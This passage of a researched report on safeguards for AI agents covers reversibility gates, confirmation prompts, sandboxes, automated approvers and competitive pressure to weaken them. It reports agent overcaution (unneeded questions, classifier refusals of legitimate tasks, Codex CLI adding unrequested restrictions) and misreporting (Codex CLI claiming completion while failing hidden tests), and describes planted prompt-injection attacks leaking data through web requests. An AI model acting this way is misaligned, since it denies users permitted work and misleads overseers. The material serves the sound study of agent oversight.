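The model measures only time. If an email to the wrong person and a wrong item in a shopping cart each take ten seconds to redo, the model treats them as equally serious. It could therefore schedule the check after the email has gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Their schedule is useful for the reversible parts of a task, but irreversible steps need a rule that accounts for the possible loss.

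### Asking costs less than forbidding

Sometimes an irreversible step is the purpose of a task, so a safeguard that forbids it can make the agent useless. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of usefulness. Its system searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, using a record of the current state and a handwritten list of how to reverse each tool's effects. It scores each undo step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores. It vetoes the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.8.

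The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average reward by 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1) for the four weaker models but lowered it for the two stronger ones. One of these, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On the shop tasks, the two stronger models lost more than 0.2 points each. Rewards rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

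A likely explanation is that a weak agent proposes many wrong changes, so vetoes often help, while a strong agent's changes are usually correct, so vetoes mostly block necessary work. Kang and colleagues say this is possible but not established, and they caution that task reward does not directly measure prevented harm. Their software can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of vetoing it, but they did not report how the two options compare. The experiment therefore suggests that forbidding irreversible actions can make an agent less useful, but it doesn't measure how much of that loss could be avoided by asking for confirmation.

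### Software often cannot tell what is reversible

The policy depends on identifying irreversible actions correctly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which is based on the tools the task uses and is known before the agent starts. But a list of tools is not enough to identify irreversible actions when the same call can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. For example, Waghmare and Sufi could reverse the database update only if they had saved the old values first.

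Existing labels are also inconsistent. Tools that use the Model Context Protocol can carry hints that mark them as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes and compared them with their own registry for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. It would need approval for 20 only under the registry, and for 41 only under the hints. Neither set of labels is an independent standard, so these disagreements are not error rates.

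One answer is to treat any unfamiliar action as irreversible. This is safer, but it can cancel out the expected reduction in prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied three rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did ordinary tasks with no attack. Requiring confirmation before every write, meaning any call that changes something, would have produced 1,895 prompts. Their gate, which requires confirmation for everything from compensable actions upward, would have produced 1,904. A looser rule covering only high-severity actions would have produced 1,087.

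The looser rule also protected less. In 29 other runs, a planted attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action that carried it out. The high-severity rule would have paused 9 of those actions, the rule about writes 18, and the gate all 29. These are projections from old recordings of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they don't show how people would have answered the prompts or what the agent would have done next.

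In these recordings, sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of prompts compared with asking before every write. Letting the agent proceed after saving a snapshot of a private file removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs. A coding agent that mostly edits files would probably gain more, but the recordings came from other kinds of work, such as customer service.

Another option is to let the agent judge from context whether it needs to ask. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some models did this well and others badly. In one version of the test, Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23% and Kimi K2.5 on 44%, and they asked unnecessary questions the rest of the time. The three newest models tested acted on every clear instruction and never acted when something still needed to be settled. Such judgment would let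 agents confirm selectively with fewer unnecessary questions, though clear and unclear instructions are easier to tell apart in a designed test than in real work.

### Effects that escape rollback

Restoring the agent's files does not undo what people and systems have already done in response to a change. tianpan.co's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that overwrites the preferred contact channel in a customer record, a field that a sales team uses to plan its territories. Someone can correct the field in seconds, but that won't recover a day the team has spent on the wrong visits.

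Rolling back a file can destroy other people's work, just as dropping a database table can. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring a snapshot of the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests. A merge, which tries to remove only the agent's change, preserved the colleague's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict. Software can avoid this loss by checking for later changes before it restores anything, but a person may then have to help with the recovery.

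When an action has effects outside the system, supporters can try to delay the point at which it becomes irreversible. An agent can write an email as a draft, or the software can hold the message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a dry run, in which the agent simulates a plan and shows the expected changes before making any. Delays and dry runs work for invoices and newsletters but are less useful for a live conversation or a trade at the current price, because waiting reduces the value of the action. If a harmful message has already gone out, the guide advises admitting that it cannot be recalled and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up email.

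### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

A policy that examines one action at a time can miss the effect of a sequence. If a system keeps its ten latest snapshots and an agent edits a file eleven times, each edit is reversible when the agent makes it, but the original version is gone by the end. POLAR's scoring method would miss this if it gave every undo step a high score, because the lowest score would still be high. Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% has a similar limitation, because Claude classified individual calls and could not reconstruct how they combined.

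Private information can leak in a similar way. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page. But if an agent reads the file and then requests a web address containing part of the text, the site's operator can keep that text. Once the agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore treats every call that could send information out as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination in advance. The gate would have paused 29 attack actions, including 11 that the rule about writes would have missed. All 11 depended on treating web requests as possible leaks, and when the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the total fell to 18.

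*Designing for Doubt* (2026) also points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible, so the loss includes everything that follows from it. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight before checking the dates of a conference, the loss may include the hotel and the missed event as well as the fare. L in the break-even rule should cover all of these. That makes a confirmation prompt more valuable early in a task, when a person can still change the plan.

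### Whether easy undo makes people careless

People who know they can undo an agent's mistakes may give it vaguer instructions or stop reading its work. Harmful actions would then become more common, so p in the break-even rule would rise as L fell. In the earlier example, where a snapshot reduced the loss from $5,000 to $50, harmful actions would have to become a hundred times as common to cancel the benefit. More frequent mistakes would still waste time and computing, which a rollback can't recover.

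Carelessness is more dangerous if it spreads to actions that nobody can undo. Someone used to accepting an agent's edits and repairing them later might approve a payment just as quickly. Neither the confirmation-timing study nor Waghmare and Sufi's experiments tested whether this happens. Surveys that link greater autonomy with less careful review do not isolate the effect of being able to undo mistakes.

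Developers can encourage the same habit in the agent. The tianpan.co post warns that if they reward the agent for finishing tasks and count each question as friction, its best strategy becomes acting first and apologizing later. An evaluation that resets everything after each attempt could make the problem worse unless it penalizes mistakes the agent could not have undone in real use.

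## Two predictions about competitive pressure: erosion and replacement

The companies that sell agents decide which safeguards a product has and which ones users can switch off, and they are competing for customers who dislike waiting. Some people predict erosion, in which each company loosens its safeguards a little to keep up with the others. Others predict replacement, in which companies win customers by replacing their safeguards with ones that are less of a nuisance. Approval prompts would become rarer in both cases, so a decline in prompts wouldn't show which prediction is right.

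### A race in which caution costs speed

A mathematical version of the erosion argument predates commercial AI agents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ (mu), then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

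A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures the enmity between teams. It is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Cutting safety therefore pays as long as

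ε × se/µ > ε/n.

The teams stop cutting at s = µ/(en), or never start if µ is at least en. Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Here are some results:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% |
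| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Its own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Everyone's capability | 42% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when it is worthwhile to skimp on safety. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to do so because it has little chance of winning safely, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

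The most useful quantity for thinking about agents is µ. When µ is large, the outcome of the race depends mostly on skill, and a team gains very little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technologies with a large µ. Similarly, a vendor would gain few customers by removing a safeguard that hardly slows an agent.

The model describes one race with one winner, but vendors of agents compete for customers every month, and the runner-up still makes sales. The model also treats all safety as a disadvantage. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI may need some safety to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

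### Why an uneventful run looks like proof

The teams in the race know the danger and accept it, but safeguards can also erode without anyone choosing to take a risk. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organization's work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first the company fails financially, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

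Several layers of protection can hide this drift. If someone violates one layer, usually nothing happens, because the others still work. The danger depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added equipment, allowed too many passengers, put crews under time pressure and changed the docking procedure, and none of them could see how these changes combined.

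The same could happen with agents. A developer might stop reading approval prompts because the sandbox will contain any mistake. An administrator might then connect the sandbox to the company network because a developer approves every command. Someone else might cut backups from daily to weekly to save storage, since nobody has needed one for a year. Each decision is reasonable only if the other two protections still work.

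*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned this account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift, which shows that the account is coherent but not how often real organizations drift into accidents. Rasmussen drew on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and these would not have included organizations that drifted for a while and then corrected themselves.

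The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process "normalization of deviance." An organization breaks its own safety rules without bad consequences and comes to regard the violation as normal. She studied the case of the space shuttle Challenger. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials repeatedly approved shuttle flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, which sealed joints in the booster rockets. Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

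The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. According to *The normalization of deviance in AI*, daily.dev's short summary of his essay, he argues that companies mistake a lack of successful attacks for security, while competition pushes them to release agents without proper controls. Willison (2025) recommended the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

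A careful person could easily make this mistake. In the earlier example, one action in 20,000 does $10,000 of damage. An agent that takes 200 actions a day with its safeguards off would take 6,000 actions in 30 days, and about 74% of users would see no damage in that time. If harmful actions were five times as common, 22% of users would still see none. At the 95% confidence level, a month without damage rules out only harmful-action rates above about one in 2,000, and an agent at that rate would do $1,000 of damage on an average day.

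A user who switches off a safeguard sees the benefit on the first day and keeps all of it. The damage may come months later and fall mostly on others, such as customers whose records the agent deletes. Users who learn from experience will therefore learn mainly about the benefit.

### A game between two vendors

Vendors face the same imbalance, and they also risk losing customers to a rival. Suppose two vendors share a market, and each can keep its safeguards or relax them. The table shows a vendor's profit in invented units, where x is what incidents cost the vendor itself in refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation.

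| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor keeps its safeguards** | 50 | 35 |
| **Vendor relaxes** | 65 − x | 50 − x |

Relaxing its safeguards changes the vendor's profit from 50 to 65 − x if the rival keeps its own, and from 35 to 50 − x if the rival relaxes too. In both cases the vendor gains 15 and loses x. Relaxing therefore dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does, when x is below 15, and keeping the safeguards dominates when x is above 15. At exactly 15 the vendor has no preference.

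At x = 10, both vendors relax their safeguards and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept them. Each hoped to take 15 from the other, but those gains cancel out and both still pay for the incidents.

Only the costs the vendor bears count towards x. Suppose incidents caused by each vendor's relaxed product do 40 units of harm, of which the vendor pays for 10 and its users and other people bear 30. Then x is 10, so both vendors relax their safeguards and the total harm is 80. If courts or contracts made each vendor pay for more than three-eighths of the harm it causes, x would rise above 15 and both would keep their safeguards.

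The game's market has a fixed size, but in practice an agent that can work unattended may attract people who would never have bought one that kept stopping to ask. Both vendors could then earn more than 50 by relaxing their safeguards, and their users might be better off too.

The vendors in the game also choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every quarter, with x = 10, and that each will relax permanently if the other relaxes first. The first to relax earns 55 instead of 50 for one quarter, then 40 instead of 50 in every later quarter. Restraint pays for any vendor that values next quarter's profit at least a third as much as this quarter's. This restraint is fragile because vendors must notice when a rival relaxes. A company that quietly makes its automated approver more lenient might keep its extra customers for a long time. Vendors therefore need to know how careful their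 rivals are, which is different from knowing how capable they are, the dangerous knowledge in the race model.

### How competition could improve safeguards

People who expect replacement would add a third choice to the game. Suppose a vendor can develop a safeguard that protects as well as approval prompts but removes two-thirds of the inconvenience. It would take 10 units of business from a rival that still used prompts, compared with 15 for a product with relaxed safeguards. Let r be what the new safeguard costs to develop and run. If customers move in proportion to the difference in convenience, each vendor does best with whichever option has the highest value here, regardless of its rival's choice:

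- keep the prompts: 0
- replace them: 10 − r
- relax: 15 − x

At x = 10, replacing the prompts beats relaxing if r is below 5. If r is 2, both vendors replace them and earn 48 each, compared with 40 if both relaxed. The new safeguard also lowers the value of x above which vendors avoid relaxing to 7, from 15 when their only alternative was to keep the prompts. So competition can produce better safeguards even when vendors pay for only part of the harm, provided someone can build a good one cheaply enough.

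The weak point is the assumption that the new safeguard protects as well as the old one. If it lets more harm through, users would bear most of the extra harm, and the vendor would pay for only some of it. The vendor might then choose a safeguard that is cheap, pleasant to use and somewhat less protective, and describe the change as an improvement.

Whether a new safeguard protects as well as what it replaces also depends on what people were doing before. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber defends Claude Code's auto mode by arguing that, for many users, the realistic alternative is bypass mode, which offers no protection at all. An approver that misses some dangerous actions would therefore still be a large improvement. The newsletter also reports Willison's objection that an AI approver, unlike a fixed rule, may not give the same answer every time. It recommends using an automated approver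 and fixed limits together.

Comparing the approver with bypass mode is fair for users who would otherwise use bypass mode, but it makes the approver look too good for users who read every prompt carefully. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users read their prompts and catch 90% of harmful actions, while the other 90 use bypass mode and catch none. If all of them switch to an approver that catches half, the average share of harmful actions caught rises from 9% to 50%, but the share for the 10 careful users falls from 90% to 50%. The switch is replacement for the 90 and erosion for the 10, who may have the most to lose.

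The other part of the replacement argument is that outsiders will raise x. Large customers can demand better controls before they buy, insurers can charge more for a risky product, and courts or regulators can make a vendor pay for harm to other people. A well-publicized incident can strengthen all these pressures at once, which may bring back safeguards vendors had dropped.

Machinery law shows how a legal duty can encourage replacement rather than erosion. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), the EU's Machinery Directive required manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It is foreseeable that people will defeat a protective device that obstructs their work, so the manufacturer cannot simply blame the operator. A similar rule for agents would give vendors a reason to improve a prompt that users find unbearable, instead of keeping it as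 a defence against lawsuits.

Outside pressure can also fail. Rasmussen found that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had made ships' insurers and the national authorities that oversaw shipping ineffective. An insurer that competes for business has its own reason to be lenient. He also noted that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and that they had come to rely more on a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards because technology was changing so fast. He doubted that safety campaigns have lasting effects, because they work only while they continue to counter the pressure to save money. If he is right, safeguards that return after an incident will weaken again once attention fades.

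### Machine guards in German factories

Factories have decades of experience with safeguards that interfere with work. Some machines have a door that keeps hands away from moving parts and a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. Workers can defeat the switch, for example by removing the metal key from the door and leaving it in the switch.

In 2006, Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella organization is now called DGUV, published a study of how people defeat protective devices on machines. It used 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, roughly two-thirds of them completed by inspectors and workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated 37% of the devices. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% permanently defeated and 23% temporarily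 defeated. These figures are estimates by people who know the factories, and nobody counted the devices.

The study also examined 202 cases of tampering in detail, which fit the erosion argument well. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of the cases required no special tool or other material. When workers had defeated a device for a particular job, such as setting up the machine, they left it defeated during normal automatic operation 69% of the time. Inspectors and safety specialists rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. According to the report, people conclude after a thousand uneventful occasions that nothing ever happens. Yet 40 of the 202 machines had already had an accident or a near miss, though tampering was not necessarily the sole cause.

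The company tolerated the tampering in nearly 60% of the cases. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to tamper with the machine, and in 10 the machine came with the means to do it. A manufacturer that helps customers bypass its own safeguard has made much the same choice as the vendor in the game that relaxes its safeguards.

Other findings support the replacement prediction. The most common reasons for tampering concerned speed, with 43% of the answers mentioning saving time, time pressure or higher output. Tampering was much less common with devices that did not slow people down. In the insurers' later survey of 839 people, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with switches. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for a group of devices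 that includes light barriers, which stop the machine when something interrupts a beam. A light barrier lets the operator see and reach the work, and it intervenes only when someone is in danger.

The 2006 report therefore recommended replacing guards with light barriers in some cases and adding an operating mode for jobs that the guard made difficult. In such a mode, the tool might run slowly while the operator watched it up close. On 30% to 40% of the machines on which workers had defeated a safeguard for set-up or automatic operation, the job could not be done safely with the safeguard in place. KANBrief's first design principle is to remove the incentive to tamper, ahead of making tampering difficult and detecting it.

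Neither survey proves that these changes work, because nobody replaced the guards on a set of machines and compared tampering before and after. Light barriers are also harder to defeat with simple tools, so convenience may explain only part of the difference. Some companies thought the alternatives too expensive for the risk involved. Light barriers also can't stop pieces of metal that fly out of the machine, as a solid guard does. A new safeguard for agents could have the same defect if it covered only the most obvious danger that the old one prevented.

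The trend since 2006 is disappointing for anyone who expects replacement to happen by itself. DGUV notes that directives and standards have increasingly addressed tampering since then, and that manufacturers must now avoid creating incentives for it. But when DGUV repeated its survey between 2020 and 2022, respondents from wood and metal companies estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 39.6% of their machines, compared with an average of 27.2% across all industries. Tampering causes an estimated 10,000 injuries a year, according to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a report on the second survey.

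Tampering may still have declined despite these numbers, because the two surveys measured different things. The 2006 report estimated the share of protective devices that had been defeated, although DGUV's press release at the time described the 37% as a share of machines. The later survey asked about machines, and a machine with five devices counted even if people had defeated only one. It also covered woodworking and recruited respondents partly through social media. Among its respondents, 57.3% thought tampering had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common. Overall, the surveys don't seem to provide clear evidence of a large fall, despite an insurance system with its own inspectors and a legal duty on manufacturers.

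Buyers do seem to matter. Among respondents from large companies, 65.2% said their company took tampering into account when it bought machines, compared with 34.0% from companies with fewer than 50 employees. The estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards was 23.1% in the large companies and 37.1% in the small ones. The share was also higher where managers tolerated tampering (33%) than where they didn't (22.9%). These correlations fit the claim that demanding customers get better safeguards, but large companies also differ from small ones in many other ways.

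The temptation to switch off an agent's safeguards should be stronger than the temptation to defeat a machine guard, because someone who defeats a guard risks their own hand, while someone who switches off an agent's safeguards often risks other people's data. But bad safeguards can be replaced faster in software. A badly designed machine may stay in a factory for decades, while a software vendor can give every user a better safeguard, or remove an existing one, in a single update.

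### Telling erosion from replacement

The two predictions differ about what happens after a vendor removes or loosens a safeguard.

| What to observe | If safeguards are eroding | If better ones are replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| What follows a removed safeguard | Nothing, or something that misses more harm | Something that misses no more harm and costs users less |
| Harmful actions per million, on similar work | More | The same or fewer |
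| Use of bypass mode on machines with valuable data, once an easier safeguard is available | Stays level or grows | Falls |
| What vendors do when a rival loosens its safeguards | Loosen their own | Offer something as convenient that protects better |
| Products for customers who can make the vendor pay for harm | Loosen along with the rest | Stay strict, or improve first |
| New restrictions a year after a serious incident | Have lapsed | Remain, or have given way to something better |

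The second row is the most direct test, and it requires measuring incidents per action. If people use agents ten times as much while each action becomes half as likely to cause harm, the number of incidents will still grow fivefold. News reports of more accidents would then look like erosion even though agents had become safer. The rates also have to come from similar work, because people may give agents riskier jobs as they come to trust them.

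Harmful actions are so rare that few people can measure their rate. If the rate doubled from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000, a sample of 400,000 actions would contain about 40 harmful ones instead of 20, which is enough to notice. A single user whose agent takes 200 actions a day would need five and a half years to collect that many actions. A vendor with 10,000 such users would need about five hours, but a vendor that had loosened its safeguards would have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders can instead plant dangerous actions in a test and count how many a safeguard stops before and after a vendor changes it. To test approval prompts, they would need real people who are tired at the end of a long day.

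## How much each safeguard slows or limits an agent

A vendor can win customers by loosening a safeguard only if the safeguard was making the agent less useful to them. Researchers and vendors have measured this effect in different units, including pull requests, prompts, test scores and tokens, so the safeguards can't be ranked exactly. The better studies suggest that a tightly restricted environment lowers an agent's success rate by roughly 7 to 18 percentage points, and that having a model predict the consequences of each action can increase computation sixfold. The most familiar drawback is the time people lose to approval prompts, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest.

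### Approval prompts and the 25% figure

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that among its Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed code changes, usually for a colleague to review. Auto mode removes most approval prompts, so the figure may reflect how much the prompts had slowed users down, but Anthropic didn't explain how it got the number, including how many people it counted, over what period, and whether it compared them with other customers or with their own earlier output.

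If the comparison was between auto mode users and other customers, the two groups probably differed to begin with. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users had either chosen it or worked for a company that had. Developers who give agents a lot of long tasks have the most reason to switch to it, and they would probably ship more in any mode. Suppose half of all developers are heavy users who ship 15 pull requests a month and half are light users who ship 10, whatever mode they use. If 80% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users adopt auto mode, the adopters average 14 and everyone else averages 11, a 27% difference that auto mode did not cause.

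Comparing people with their own earlier output would avoid this problem, but people may switch just as they start a large project or get a better model, which would create a similar one. The figure could also be too low, because some people in the comparison may have been using bypass mode and so already had no prompts slowing them down.

The prompts would have to cause a lot of waiting to account for the 25% gain. Anthropic says they require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 100 decisions take about 17 minutes and 300 take 50 minutes, about a tenth of an eight-hour day. For most developers, the rest of the gain would have to come from agents no longer sitting idle, from people running more agents or longer tasks, or from differences between the users.

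More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software either. A colleague may reject a pull request, or it may only fix a bug that an earlier one introduced. An agent can also split one change into three. Each extra request takes reviewers' time, which the figure doesn't count, so a team with overworked reviewers could produce 25% more pull requests and release nothing extra.

### The overhead of an automated approver

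Auto mode also delays some harmless actions and blocks others, though Anthropic designed it to limit both effects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when an action needs checking, a model first gives a one-token answer, yes or no, on whether to block it. The model reasons at length only if that answer is yes. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which then had to wait for the slower check. The slower check reduced the false blocks to 0.4%.

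An agent usually needs one retry after a false block. It receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the job. Anthropic says only that the checks use a small number of extra tokens per call, and in August it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for those tokens. It hasn't published how long the checks take.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action. It considers this evidence that the approver is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. The figure can't establish that, because it counts both correct and false blocks, and either kind could be the majority. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions that reach the approver has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

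### Sandboxes remove prompts and add upkeep

Claude Code's sandbox interrupts users less often because commands can run inside it without approval. These commands can change files only in the working folder, and their internet traffic goes through a separate program that allows only approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

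Anthropic gave no sample size, period or method for this figure either, and its engineers may be unusually good at configuring their own product. A fall in prompts also measures only the interruptions the sandbox prevents, not the delays it causes. If a command fails because it can't reach a file, the agent could spend ten minutes looking for a workaround without changing the number of prompts.

Anthropic has since called sandboxing "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. If a project starts using a library from a new website, for example, the agent can't install it until someone approves the site. The sandbox's makers also have to maintain it, and Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have involved containment. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this work takes.

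### What restrictions do to task success

There is much better evidence on how often restrictions make an agent fail. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software or setting up a server. Each agent was a particular model in a particular program, such as Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. It attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

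- **Control:** the agent had full administrator rights, an open network and permission to write anywhere.
- **Non-root:** the agent lost its administrator rights but kept the open network and writable files.
- **High:** the agent also lost access to all but about 205 approved internet domains, could write only to a few folders, and had no way to regain administrator powers.

The researchers took the strictest restrictions from common company practice and linked them to security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. They didn't tell the agents about any of these restrictions, so an agent discovered one only when a command failed.

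At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and every agent's running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but its bill for all 89 tasks rose from $46.20 to $123.49. GPT-5.6 Luna's bill rose only from $13.28 to $15.41, while its success rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%. The cost per solved task, which accounts for both changes, roughly tripled for Grok 4.5 and rose by about half for Luna.

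Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks could be solved only by doing something the restrictions prohibited. On the other 82, the researchers had shown that a permitted solution existed, yet average success still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Success had already dropped to 66.9% at the non-root level, so losing administrator rights accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. A company that wants its sandbox to limit agents less might therefore start by giving them a permitted way to install software.

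The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time, and in nearly all the rest it finished with a wrong solution. Even successful runs took 13% more time and 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same tasks without restrictions. The researchers also had one agent do a task that involved building a compiler, 100 times without restrictions and 100 times under the strictest ones. Under the strictest restrictions, it succeeded in 84% of runs, about as often as without restrictions, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high. When the agent couldn't install a tool in the usual way, it typically rebuilt the tool from source code.

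The restrictions mainly affected tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. When replayed under the restrictions, 50 of the benchmark's own solutions still succeeded. On those tasks, the agents' success rate hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs averaged 2.59 times their usual level. A company could run the same check before giving agents a new sandbox, by replaying completed jobs to see which ones fail.

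The study probably overstates how much a well-maintained sandbox would hinder an agent. The researchers deliberately kept the list of approved websites fixed, even when a task needed a site that wasn't on it. An administrator would usually add the site, which takes some upkeep but keeps the task from failing. An agent that knew the rules might also waste less time testing them, and a person could grant exceptions. Two of the benchmark's checks added a smaller error by rejecting valid solutions that the agent had installed in an unusual folder. However, Terminal-Bench tasks run in self-contained environments, so they don't show what happens when an agent needs a company's internal systems. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

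The experiment also happened to measure a safeguard that users don't control. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers on their servers that can refuse requests about subjects such as hacking. These refusals affected five of the 12 agents. At the control level, they caused 1.3% of those agents' runs to fail, and no agent lost more than 2.2 percentage points. But all the refusals came from 16 of the 89 tasks, so the average understates the effect on people who work in the affected fields. Every Claude model in the study refused requests in the same protein-design task.

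### Written rules and a misapplied instruction

Many teams put a file of rules in a project for agents to read. This is easy to set up and needs no separate enforcement software, but an agent may apply the rules where nobody wanted them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), an independent study, compared three conditions: no file, a 278-word file of security and coding rules, and a neutral file of almost the same length with no checkable rules. The neutral file helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having more to read. Permission prompts were off in all three.

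Claude Code worked on 20 small web applications, and Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked on 12 each. Each application had a three-step task and hidden tests. On average, the finished code passed 98.2% of the tests when the agents had no file, 97.0% when they had the neutral file and 90.9% when they had the rules. When Dhuri compared each agent with itself on the same application, the rules lowered the pass rate by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 13.4).

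Almost all of this drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed every test with the neutral file. Without Codex CLI, the drop was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

The cause was a rule meant to stop an application from carrying out the same request twice. Under the rule, the agent had to require a unique key from the sender for any operation that someone might retry, such as a payment. Codex CLI also required the key for operations the tasks hadn't mentioned, such as issuing a new password for a program. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the application rejected their requests. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex CLI passed all its own tests and reported that it had completed the task, but its code failed more than half the hidden tests.

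Dhuri admits this was a defensible reading of the file. Another line required agents to do exactly what each task specified, but a third required them to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The hidden tests reflect his view of which rule should take priority. In a real company, the extra key might have prevented some duplicate requests, but it would also have broken every existing program that didn't send one.

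The rules added little to the running cost. With Claude Code, a three-step task cost about $0.78 without the rules file and 3 cents more with it. The neutral file added about as much, so the extra cost came from reading the file, not from following the rules. Codex CLI used about 24,000 more tokens with the rules than with the neutral file, around 8% of its usual total.

The size of the Codex CLI result is uncertain. Dhuri ran each combination once, and the 11 badly failed steps come from only four applications, where later steps inherited the first step's mistake. He also wrote the rules, applications and tests and did all the scoring himself. The study is good evidence that a reasonable-looking rule can do a lot of damage to one agent's work and almost none to another's, but a team can't use it to estimate how much its own rules file will hurt its agent's work.

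### Predicting the consequences of each action

A predictive guardrail uses a model to forecast the outcome of a proposed action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three setups. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the second, it could ask for predictions and was free to ignore them. In the third and strictest, the guardrail checked each eligible action and blocked any that looked too risky. The agent then had to propose a different action, which the guardrail also checked.

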